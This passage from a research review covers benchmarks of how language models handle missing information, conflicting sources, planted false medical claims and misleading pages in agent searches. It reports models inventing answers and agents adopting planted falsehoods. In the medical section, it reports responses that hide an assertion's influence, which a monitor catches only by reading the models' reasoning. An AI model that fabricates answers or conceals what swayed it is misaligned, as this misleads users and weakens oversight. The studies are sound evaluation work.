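| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 28% → 16% | 55% → 23% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 25% → 15% | 54% → 11% | 70% → 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 17% → 12% | 36% → 12% | 61% → 62% |

In all three models, unfinished responses fell more than invented answers, so the remedy works largely by stopping reasoning that would otherwise not have finished. The remedy also depends on the inserted instruction. When the researchers ended the reasoning early without it, Qwen3-8B invented answers to 30% of the problems, up from 17% with no remedy.

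Gu and colleagues retrained their models instead. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes a model first check the question and write either "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop and abstain. The model first learns this format from 1,091 examples. RL then rewards it for abstaining on incomplete questions and for answering complete ones correctly, and penalizes it for abstaining on complete ones. They compared this method with ordinary RL on the same kind of questions and with prompting the original model to check for missing information first.

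| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Right on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| with the prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| with ordinary RL | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| with Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| with the prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
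| with ordinary RL | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| with Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

Gu and colleagues emphasize that after Judge-Then-Solve, the models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they noticed a gap. The format nearly guarantees this, since training rewards the model for stopping as soon as it writes "unanswerable". The overall abstention rate is more informative, and it differs between the two models. The DeepSeek model learned to notice far more gaps. The Qwen model noticed no more than it did with the prompt, so training raised its abstention rate by only about 7 percentage points, and it still missed more than a quarter of the incomplete questions.

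Both models also answered fewer complete questions correctly, so whether the method helps depends on how often users leave something out. If a justified abstention is worth as much as a right answer, both models do better than their unchanged versions once about 7% of questions are incomplete. The researchers ran each training setup only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

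The results for ordinary RL help explain the finding from AbstentionBench. RL lowered abstention in Tülu 3, which was rewarded for correct answers. But it roughly tripled abstention in both of Gu and colleagues' models, whose training included incomplete questions and rewarded abstaining on them. The effect of RL on abstention therefore depends on which questions and rewards the developers choose.

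### Newer models

Researchers tested both remedies on fairly small open models, and AbstentionBench's original results cover models such as GPT-4o and o1. Gu and colleagues used parts of AbstentionBench in their 2026 experiments, but the two models they tested date from 2025. None of these scores shows how the strongest models of December 2026 handle incomplete questions.

Anthropic tests its models for "input hallucination", which includes responding as if a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder had been provided. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 93.8% on requests with missing context, up from 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. On requests that required a tool the model didn't have, the score rose from 61.8% to 84.8%. Earlier models often made up results as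 if they had run a command or queried a database, while Mythos Preview's responses stated that the tool was unavailable and offered an alternative.

In June 2026, Anthropic also described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, though that judgment covered more than missing input. These results suggest progress on at least the more obvious gaps. A missing attachment is probably easier to notice than a missing shipping charge, so the scores are not comparable with those from altered math problems.

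*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a better-known measure of hallucination, contains 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. One question is about the energy content of a ton of coal coke. The questions are complete, but the models get no documents or search tools, so they may lack the knowledge to answer. To abstain at the right time, a model must recognize the limits of its memory. In the shipping problem, a model must instead recognize that the question omits necessary information, which no amount of knowledge could supply.

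AbstentionBench gives some reason to think a model could be good at one and bad at the other. The models it tested did far better on questions with unknown answers than on medical questions that left out patient details. More accurate models also tended to abstain more on incomplete school math problems but less on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

AA-Omniscience also defines its hallucination rate in an unusual way, as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. In November 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions (81% of the remaining 61%). Grok 4 was equally accurate but had a hallucination rate of 64%, so it gave wrong answers to about 39% of all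 questions. The prompt told both models that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer.

A year later, the lowest rates had fallen sharply. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2025, but harder questions are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

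A low rate can come from caution as well as knowledge, and a model that never answered would score 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 70% of those it did not get right. Carbon's figures imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 would score higher than Carbon. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer instead of 1, Carbon would score about 45 points per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 about 2.

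## Tests built from real web pages and medical records

Researchers who plant a contradiction in a document or delete a fact from it know the right answer, but the altered documents may not resemble what a search engine returns. A real search can return an outdated figure, a plain mistake and a page about the wrong person all at once. Real pages also have publishers and often dates, which a careful reader can use to choose between them. But somebody has to decide what the right answer is, and both the pages and the answer may change later.

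An early example is *WikiContradict* (2024), whose 253 cases come from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had identified. Annotators picked out the conflicting passages and wrote at least one question that exposed each contradiction. The models of the time often failed to identify or properly handle the conflicts. Collecting such data is laborious, so *Consensus or Conflict* adapts existing fact-checking datasets instead. Its benchmark, NATCONFQA, requires a model to find all the valid answers to a question and identify which pairs conflict.

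### How often search results disagree

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* found conflicting search results for about 25% of 1,510 unambiguous questions. Liu and colleagues took questions that an older dataset, AmbigQA, labeled as unambiguous, and collected Google's short extracts from up to ten results for each. One paid annotator per question read the extracts and marked a conflict if they suggested more than one answer. For 10% of the questions, the extracts suggested at least three. Answers differed for almost 40% of questions beginning with "how" and about 20% of those beginning with "who".

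Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, restate this result as 25% of questions retrieving "contradictory evidence", but the annotators counted any difference between answers. They also saw only extracts, and as in the Toyota example, reading the full article can remove an apparent conflict. Both choices probably raise the figure. But most of the questions ask for a name, date or place, and broader questions might produce more disagreement. The 25% is best read as how often Google's extracts suggested more than one answer to a short factual question in 2024.

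The answer key is also uncertain. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, 88% of the answers matched the annotators'. Agreement on whether there was a conflict was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.62). The annotators' most common reason for choosing an answer was that most of the extracts supported it, so if several pages had copied the same mistake, the key could contain it too.

All three models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse on the questions with conflicts. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the answer key exactly 43% of the time on those questions and 54% of the time on the others. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 36% and 53%. The conflict may not explain the whole gap, because questions that attract different answers may be harder anyway. When the extracts came only from trusted websites, GPT-4o-mini's score fell slightly on questions with conflicts and by more on those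 without, perhaps because the filter also removed useful evidence.

### Right facts in the wrong kind of answer

Cattan and colleagues built their benchmark, CONFLICTS, from longer passages taken from the full pages. It has 458 questions, each with about nine search results. They took the questions from earlier collections that tend to produce disagreement, so the mix of labels below does not show how common each kind of conflict is on the web.

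| Label | Questions |
|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 |
| Compatible answers to different readings of the question | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 |
| Outdated information | 62 |
| Misinformation | 5 |

The last row shows little misinformation, although many experiments with planted evidence use false documents. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most misinformation out of the top ten results by demoting unreliable pages. Annotators could also have missed some cases, since a falsehood that every page repeats would look like agreement. False pages can still do harm when they appear, but experiments with them are weak evidence of how models handle the outdated figures and differences of opinion that made up most of the incompatible answers here.

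For the 228 questions with a single right answer, a response has to include that answer. Every response should also suit the cause of the conflict. The next table shows how models did when given only the question and the search results, and how often their responses suited the conflict when the prompt also named the type of conflict.

| Model (2025 or earlier) | Included the right answer | Sentences supported by the sources | Suited the conflict | Suited it when told the type |
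|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 91% | 96% | 68% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 91% | 67% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 97% | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88% | 91% | 64% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 99% | 62% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89% | 94% | 59% | 88% |

The models could write the right kind of answer, but they often failed to identify which kind the question needed. Given definitions and examples in the prompt, they named the type of conflict correctly only 53% to 65% of the time.

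Differences of opinion caused the most trouble. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking responded suitably to 36% of the questions on which sources held different opinions, compared with 74% to 83% for the other kinds of question. It often gave only one viewpoint or strongly favored one. When the sources agreed, or when a newer figure had replaced an older one, it tended to hedge unnecessarily. The scores may be less reliable because Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the responses, including its own.

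### Questions written to mislead a search

For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected the hardest questions they could write instead of a typical sample. Six researchers worked on the benchmark for eight months. They looked for questions that sound natural but lead a search engine to conflicting or unhelpful pages. One question asks which award Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio most recently won together for their work on neural networks. Most search results highlight the 2018 Turing Award, but the expected answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

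SealQA has three parts:

- SEAL-0 contains 111 questions that several models, including GPT-4.1, failed in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. Those models score 0% because the researchers selected the questions that way.
- SEAL-HARD contains 254 questions, including all of SEAL-0.
- LONGSEAL pairs each of the 254 questions with one helpful page, hidden among pages that look relevant but don't give the answer.

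Each question has a single correct answer, supported by at least one web page. A language model graded the responses and agreed with human graders on 98 of 100.

| Model | SEAL-0, with search | SEAL-HARD, with search | SEAL-HARD, without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 63.8% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 60.2% | 16.9% |
| o3 | 14.4% | 32.7% | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2% | 16.9% | 10.6% |
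| Qwen3-235B | 5.4% | 11.4% | 4.3% |
| o4-mini | 4.5% | 19.3% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.8% | 11.0% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 20.5% | 15.0% |

The newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the table does not show how well the best models of December 2026 would do. Pham and colleagues tested the GPT-5 models after publishing the questions and could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training or found them online. OpenAI's proprietary models in the table used ChatGPT's own search, while the open models received Google results that a fixed program pasted into the prompt.

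Search cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 33% to 15% on questions whose answers never change, but raised it from 0% to 5% on questions about events in 2025. The search results supplied a little new information but often led the model to replace correct answers it could give without search. The same failure occurred in the experiments with planted false documents, although here nobody had altered the pages.

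Accuracy was slightly lower when none of the search results contained the right answer than when right and wrong answers were mixed. For o3, it was 30% compared with 35%. But several models showed a similar gap without search, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

### Did more reasoning help?

Pham and colleagues report that extra reasoning effort brought no reliable gains on SealQA and sometimes lowered accuracy. On SEAL-0, the scores at low, medium and high effort were:

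- o3-mini: 1.8%, 2.7% and 1.8%
- o4-mini: 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5%
- o3: 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4%

With only 111 questions, these differences are tiny. o4-mini fell from seven right answers to five, and o3-mini's scores differ by a single question. A model's answers also vary between attempts. At medium effort, o4-mini got 5.4% right with one attempt and 16.2% when it had five attempts at each question and only one had to be right. The results are good evidence that more effort did not bring large gains for these three models, but weak evidence that it did harm. GPT-5's best score, 43.2%, came at high effort.

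Reasoning can nevertheless lead a model away from the right answer. o4-mini was asked to name the only female artist to have topped Spotify's list of most-streamed artists three years in a row, from 2020 to 2022. No woman did. In its reasoning, o4-mini noted that men had topped the list in those years, but it then took the question to be about a ranking of female artists and answered Taylor Swift. The models that noticed a missing number and invented one also answered despite finding a problem with the question.

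### How hard the questions are for people

Five graduate-level researchers who had not written any of the questions answered 50 from SEAL-HARD, with free use of Google and up to 15 minutes per question. They averaged 39%, and the best scored 64%. On the same questions, o3 scored 28%. When the researchers received five pages per question, one with the right answer and four with conflicting or misleading information, their average rose to 50%. GPT-5 scored 63.8%, close to the best human score, but on all of SEAL-HARD rather than these 50 questions.

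People and models both score low partly because the questions take a lot of work even after the right page is found. Many require counting, reading a table or comparing lists. Even when given only helpful pages, GPT-4.1 answered 48% of the questions correctly and o3-mini 57%.

In LONGSEAL, with the helpful page placed first, increasing the number of distracting pages from 12 to 30 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 24% to 4%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 33% to 30%. The position of the helpful page made little difference for the newer models.

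Answer keys for natural questions are also hard to maintain. About a quarter of the SEAL-HARD questions have answers that usually change within a year, so the researchers have to recheck them. One question asks how many offices Google has opened across three regions since January 2022. The key's answer is 11, the difference between the 34 offices on a newer Wikipedia list and the 23 on an older one. If Google closed any offices in that period, it must have opened more than 11, and a model that researched each opening could be marked wrong for giving the correct number.

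### Checking whether an answer admits a conflict

SealQA grades the final answer, so it cannot show whether a response hides a disagreement between its sources. ConflictScore, which Liu and colleagues released in June 2026, measures this. A language model first splits a response into individual claims. It then compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

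The count score is the share of claims that are conflicted. The ratio score is the share of documents that contradict a claim, out of those that support or contradict it, averaged over all claims. Lower is better for both.

For example, in September 2025 they asked the search service Perplexity, "Should we all get vaccinated?" It answered that vaccination is strongly recommended for everyone, although some of the pages it had found mentioned exceptions. If the answer is treated as one claim, with two documents supporting it and two contradicting it, the count score is 1 and the ratio score is 2/4, or 0.5. A better answer would recommend vaccination in general and mention exceptions such as severe allergies. All four documents would then support at least part of the claim, and partial support counts, so both scores would fall to 0. A standard faithfulness score would accept even the first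 answer, since two documents support it.

To validate the method, Liu and colleagues tested whether it could tell conflicted claims from others in 2,293 cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right in 93% of them. More than half of the cases come from datasets with planted false passages, which may be easier to recognize. On web pages about controversial questions, the model reported a conflict in 13 of the 79 cases labeled as having none. In a sample of 50 of its apparent errors, 28 were due to labels that were wrong or out of date.

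This validates the detection of conflicts, but a low score does not always mean a better response, because ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable. Suppose a response says that season 5 of *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017, and two pages support this while one gives the wrong date. The claim counts as conflicted, with a ratio of 1/3, although Cattan and colleagues consider the response correct. The score therefore suits differences of opinion better than simple errors.

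This scoring method can also penalize careful attribution. If a report accurately says that one source found a benefit and another found none, the program may split the statement into two claims and count each as conflicted. When three models wrote reports on 100 controversial topics, between 50% and 56% of their claims were conflicted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such splitting may have inflated the scores of reports with detailed attribution.

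They also tried using the method to correct answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, using ten Google results for each, and then reconsidered after seeing which claims were conflicted. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 84.2% to 85.2% for GPT-4.1-mini. Simply instructing the models to pay attention to the evidence raised accuracy to 86.8% and 84.5%. The feedback sometimes made answers worse. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, but changed its answer because several official-looking pages said chewing it was illegal too.

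### False claims added to medical questions

The two largest medical tests here contain no real patient records. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) built *MedMisBench* from 10,932 multiple-choice questions in five existing datasets. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write a false sentence supporting each wrong option, then added one of these sentences to each question. In one example, a false rule attributed to an authority led a model to choose the wrong treatment for melanoma.

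On average, 11 model configurations answered 71% of the original questions correctly, but only 38% when a false sentence was added. About half of their right answers became wrong, usually switching to the option the false sentence supported (conditional deference was 45%). Higher accuracy on the original questions did not guarantee more resistance to the false sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 83.5%, but lost 65% of its right answers, while GPT-5.4 had 81.3% and lost 36%.

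Models lost 18.5% of their right answers when the false sentence was presented as a patient's belief, 65% when it was stated plainly and 69.5% when it cited an authority such as a guideline. False exceptions to a rule and false numerical thresholds did much more damage than irrelevant details.

Some of the changed answers may reflect a reasonable reading of the test. The text of an exam question is normally true, so a model may treat a plain statement in it as part of the case. Clinicians and medical researchers who checked a sample found that the original answer remained correct in only 84% of the items. In the rest, a model that changed its answer may not have made a mistake. Both problems make the models look somewhat more gullible than they are, but they can't easily explain why some models lost far more right answers than others on the same questions.

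When the context included a true sentence supporting the right option as well as false ones supporting all the others, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any added sentences. The models did much better when they could compare the false claim with a true one, although they still lost 19% of their original right answers. A search tool also helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger of two Gemini models, reducing the share of right answers it lost on one set of very hard questions from 81.5% to 16%.

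More reasoning effort had mixed effects, as in SealQA, but the sample here was large. With more effort, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost a slightly smaller share of their right answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite became more accurate on the original questions, but the share of right answers it lost rose from 37.5% to 54%.

The panel also reviewed responses to 89 of the altered questions and judged that 34 of the responses were wrong, were clearly influenced by the false claim and could cause serious harm. This is not an estimate of how often such harm would occur, because every question in the sample contained a planted falsehood and 75 of the 89 responses were wrong, a higher share than in the benchmark as a whole.

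### A bare assertion against fabricated evidence

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used 8,627 of the MedMisBench questions to compare two kinds of falsehood: the benchmark's fabricated clinical claim, and a statement they introduced that the wrong option was correct, with no reason given. The table shows how often each model chose that option and how often its visible response failed to mention the added sentence. They measured the second rate on a subset of 1,153 questions.

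| Model | Chose it after fabricated evidence | Chose it after bare assertion | Evidence not mentioned | Assertion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion was more persuasive for every model, whereas in earlier experiments added detail usually made a false statement more persuasive. One possible reason is that a model can check a clinical claim against its medical knowledge, while a bare assertion contains nothing to check and may look like an answer key. The models did not follow every hint. All three chose the correct option more than 88% of the time when the added sentence supported it, and GPT-5.4 gave almost no weight to an assertion attributed to a patient.

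A reader would often be unable to tell that the assertion had affected the answer. GPT-5.4 chose the asserted wrong option in 61% of the responses that did not mention the assertion, but it chose the wrong option in only 2% of the responses that did not mention fabricated evidence.

The models' written reasoning revealed more, mentioning the added sentence in 81% to 98% of cases. A second language model, given guidance on what to look for, read an open model's reasoning and caught 78% of the answers that the false sentence had changed, while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. When it read only the visible responses, it never caught more than 32%. This gap matters for hospitals because the companies behind the leading models usually withhold the full reasoning.

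### Conflicts in real patient records

False claims also enter real medical records without any attacker. Linzmayer and Elhadad describe how a mistaken diagnosis can be copied from one progress note to the next until it looks like confirmed history. A model that reads the whole record would then find many notes supporting the diagnosis, all repeating one error. Neither medical test reproduces this, because each adds a single sentence to a self-contained question.

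MIMIC-DOS, a dataset released in April 2026 along with a system called CARE, is closer to hospital practice. It draws on MIMIC, a large collection of anonymized hospital records, and covers patients whose reported condition and measured signs disagree. Both may be accurate, since a patient can feel better while their blood pressure is falling. A model that uses only the more reliable source could then miss the disagreement, which is the most important fact.

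## Experiments with agents that search for their own evidence

Because a search agent chooses what to read and when to stop, it can reach a false answer in two ways. It may stop before it finds the document that would have corrected it, or it may find that document and ignore it. More searching can help in the first case but not in the second, because the agent already has the correction in its context.

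### One false page among true records

*DRNoise* (2026) contains 100 tasks that an agent has to answer by combining scattered records. One question asks for the supplier whose safety certificate was valid on 31 March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on time. A vendor directory gives Brindle Components the code V-73 and Orison Fabrication the code V-18. Other documents list when certifications expire and when shipments were due and arrived. By matching the codes, an agent can identify Brindle Components as the answer. A separate set of records, based on payment accounts and gate arrivals, leads to the same answer.

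Each agent attempted every task in two versions. In the clean version, it searched these records and a large shared collection of background documents. The noisy version added one page, a short trade publication review that names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions. The page looks ordinary and gives the agent no instructions, but the records refute it. An agent can rule out Orison by finding one late shipment or an expired certificate, but to confirm Brindle it has to find the certificate and all three deliveries and check the other candidates.

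The tasks cover ten kinds of work, including ranking candidates, finding the latest qualifying date and adding up costs. Each search returned extracts from five documents, and an agent could take up to 100 steps. The table gives averages over three runs. Conditional deference is again the share of the model's right answers that it replaced with the false one.

| Model | Right, clean version | Right, with the false page | Conditional deference |
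|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

All five models are older than the best models of December 2026. Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points because it could solve few of the tasks even without the false page. GPT-5.4 and MiMo v2.5 were almost equally accurate on the clean version, but MiMo lost nearly all of its correct answers when the false page was present. Accuracy on the clean version therefore did not determine how well a model resisted the false page.

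On the ten yes-or-no tasks, any wrong answer matches the false one, which could inflate the deference rate. But in the GPT-5.4 run used for follow-up tests, deference was at least 87% on the other tasks. The drop also appeared with MiroFlow, an agent with a different design, in which GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%. When keyword search replaced search by meaning, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 clean tasks, and it gave the false answer on all 23 when the page was present.

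### Did the agent miss the records or ignore them?

In the follow-up run, GPT-5.4 solved 81 clean tasks and 12 noisy ones. In every noisy task, it found the false page and at least one record supporting the true answer. It searched an average of 4.5 times on noisy tasks, compared with 7.1 on clean ones, and retrieved a complete chain of records in 16% of noisy tasks, compared with 45% of clean ones. On 68 tasks it replaced a right answer with the false one, and it had retrieved a complete chain in only 10 of these.

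These figures show that the agent read less when the false page was available, but not necessarily that it always read too little. It solved 81 clean tasks while retrieving a complete chain in only 45. In the rest, it must have combined parts of both chains or filled a gap by inference.

When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records at once, it solved all 100 tasks without the false page and 91 with that page included. At least 59 of the 68 tasks it failed while searching must be among those 91, so the model could reconcile the evidence for most of its failed tasks when it had all the records. But early stopping may not explain all of the failures, because a model that is given the records also doesn't have to work out which documents matter.

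The false page was influential partly because it was the only document that stated an answer outright. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a page that directly stated the true answer, the number of tasks answered correctly in the noisy version rose from 12 to 63. GPT-5.4 still gave the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved in the clean version.

The researchers also read the full search history of three failures. In one, the agent stopped after two searches, when the records it had seen were still compatible with both the true and the false answer. Another was a variant of the supplier question. By its seventh search, the agent had found that Palisade Coatings met every condition and that a delivery from Rook Machining, due at 11:30, had arrived at 12:06. It saw the late delivery again on its ninth search but still answered Rook Machining, the answer on the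 false page. Without that page, it had answered the same task correctly after only five searches. In the third failure, the agent also kept the false answer after finding a record that contradicted it. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate different failures, so they don't show how common each one is.

### Instructions to verify

With a general instruction to check that its documents supported its answer and to keep searching instead of stopping at the first plausible one, GPT-5.4 got 28 tasks right, up from 12, and its conditional deference fell from 84% to 69%. A more specific instruction was to check any summaries that stated an answer directly against individual records, and to follow the records if the two disagreed. With this instruction, the agent got 67 tasks right and its conditional deference fell to 20%. Requiring the agent to cite at least two independent records had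 nearly the same effect, with 64 tasks right.

The jump to 67 is good evidence that GPT-5.4 could find and use the records once it knew what to look for. It is weaker evidence that the instruction would help in general, because the researchers wrote it with the false page in mind. In *DRNoise*, the records are always right when a summary contradicts them. The benchmark has no tasks in which a newer report corrects an error in old records, and in those cases the same instruction would favor the wrong source.

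The apparent source of the false answer also affected how much the agent deferred to it. Deference was 84% when the answer appeared in an ordinary trade review, but fell to 54% when it appeared in a hedged post on an anonymous forum. Presenting it as an official audit report left deference about the same as for the trade review, at 83%.

### How early stopping can undo a capable agent

*DRNoise* includes a theorem about an agent that has read a false claim and not yet refuted it. Suppose the agent needs *m* steps of progress to reach the refutation. At each point before it gets there, it stops with probability at most *s*, and each further search makes progress with probability at least *p*. The theorem gives the lowest possible chance that the agent reaches the refutation before it stops. If *s* is above zero, even an unlimited search budget cannot raise that minimum to 100%, because the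 agent may stop before it finds the refutation.

In the simplest case, every search makes progress and the agent always answers correctly once it has the refutation. The worst agent that fits these assumptions gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

If *s* is 0.2 and *m* is 3, the agent gets through all three steps with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, and gives the false answer 49% of the time. With five steps, it gives the false answer 67% of the time. With three steps and only half of the searches making progress, it gives the false answer 70% of the time, however many searches the budget allows. The same agent can score 100% on the clean tasks, which have no ready-made answer for it to stop at.

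The researchers did not measure *s*, *p* or *m* for any real agent. The theorem shows that a large gap between clean and noisy accuracy can occur without any lack of skill, but it does not show that early stopping caused the gap in GPT-5.4. The simple formula does not fit the Rook Machining case, because the agent already had the refutation when it answered.

Agents also stop searching too early on ordinary tasks. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 review the search histories of two models on existing benchmarks with no planted pages. On one benchmark, XBench-DS, GPT-5 judged that GPT-5-mini had stopped too soon in 75 of 100 tasks, compared with 1 of 100 for MiroThinker-30B, a model built for long searches. GPT-5-mini still got 41% of those tasks right, so some of the stops judged premature did no harm.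 *DoGBench* (2026) cites a similar finding from another benchmark, SeekBench, in which agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of attempts. The usual reward may contribute because, as *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out, it depends only on the final answer and ignores how the agent handled conflicting sources.

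Poor evidence can also make a search longer. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a model that wrote one document for each query, and controlled whether the document looked trustworthy, was relevant and was true. When every document seemed to come from a disreputable site, GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort used up its 100 searches on 63% of questions, up from 32%. At low effort, it abstained more often instead. Search-R1, an agent built on a small open model, hardly changed its behavior and stayed about 80% accurate. Ignoring the apparent source did not hurt its accuracy here, because the documents were true. But when the documents were irrelevant, its share of wrong answers rose from 20% to 79%.

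The false documents in this experiment were not written to agree with each other, so an agent that kept searching might never see the same wrong answer twice. In *DRNoise*, the false page gives one clear answer and the other records give none. This difference may explain why searches became shorter in one experiment and longer in the other, though the two experiments also tested different models.

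### False conclusions in long reports

Many agents write long reports instead of short answers, which gives them more chances to notice that a claim has no support. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether agents notice. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers created a false conclusion and had a model write documents that supported it. One task is about how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is unknown. The false documents claim that a new version of Gaussian, a chemistry program, has a setting that solves the problem, improves accuracy by at least 17.3% and is already used by 92% of research groups. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or rejected it.

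The researchers tested two openly available research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. One false document raised the average share of reports that adopted the false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. With five documents, the share was 58.3%, so repetition added little. The 0% is unsurprising, because an agent is unlikely to invent the same nonexistent software setting without the document. It confirms that the document caused the failures, but the reports produced without it may have contained other errors.

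The timing of the false documents made the largest difference. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when up to three false documents appeared in the first search results, and in 85.5% when they appeared after the last search, just before writing. Later searches therefore seem to displace or correct some early falsehoods. Agents could not check claims that first appeared after their last search, but they rarely left those claims out.

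The source also mattered. The adoption rate was 61% for documents attributed to prestigious institutions and 46% for those attributed to obscure ones. Documents in the style of a scientific paper had a rate of 61%, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. As in *DRNoise*, low-status sources were less persuasive, though here high prestige also had some effect.

A document's position in the search results barely mattered: the rate was 66% at the top of the list and 64.5% at the bottom. Each search returned ten results by default, so an agent could easily see the last one. Order matters more when an agent opens only a few documents. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave two open models 200 medical review questions with about 16 studies each, and scored every study from −1 to 1 according to the direction of its findings. Listing the supporting studies first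 instead of the opposing ones moved the average score of the studies the agents read by 0.24. Some of this shift is inevitable because the agents read at most four studies from a sorted list. But early findings can also influence later searches, and *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traces failures in six research agents partly to this kind of anchoring.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system. They could not change its web search, so they supplied the false documents as local files and left the live search on. The system adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one file and 54% with three. The rate was only 8% when the three files came from obscure institutions. A user who supplies a file may expect the system to rely on it, so these rates may not apply to pages the system finds by searching. Still, access to the live web often did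 not stop the system from adopting a false claim.

The same models could reject these documents when asked to check them. The researchers kept only documents that five models with search tools had all classified as misleading, so the unanimous rejection is not a success rate. But three of the five also powered the research agents, which adopted many of the same claims while working on a report. The reasoning models that noticed a missing number and answered anyway also failed to act on a problem they could detect.

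The researchers tried two defenses on DeerFlow, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. An instruction to treat all findings as unverified until reliable sources supported them lowered the range to 37% to 57%. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20% to 58%. With both defenses, the range was 15% to 62%, and one model, Intern-S1-Pro, did worse than with either defense alone. The checking agent searched the same collection, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation.

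### Conflicts that disappear between agents

In some research systems, a lead agent assigns documents to workers, and each worker reports back without seeing what the others have read (unlike in multi-agent debate, where agents discuss the same question). If one worker reads that a company's revenue was $40 million and another reads that it was $45 million, neither has reason to suspect a conflict.

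In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 numerical conflicts of this kind in the files for 11 legal due-diligence tasks. The agents had to write a report on any red flags, and their instructions did not mention the planted conflicts. The researchers compared a single agent, a lead agent that could use workers, and a lead agent that had to leave all the reading to workers. The table combines results for GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, with similar spending for each arrangement.

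| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Lead had both figures | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Workers optional | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Workers required | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

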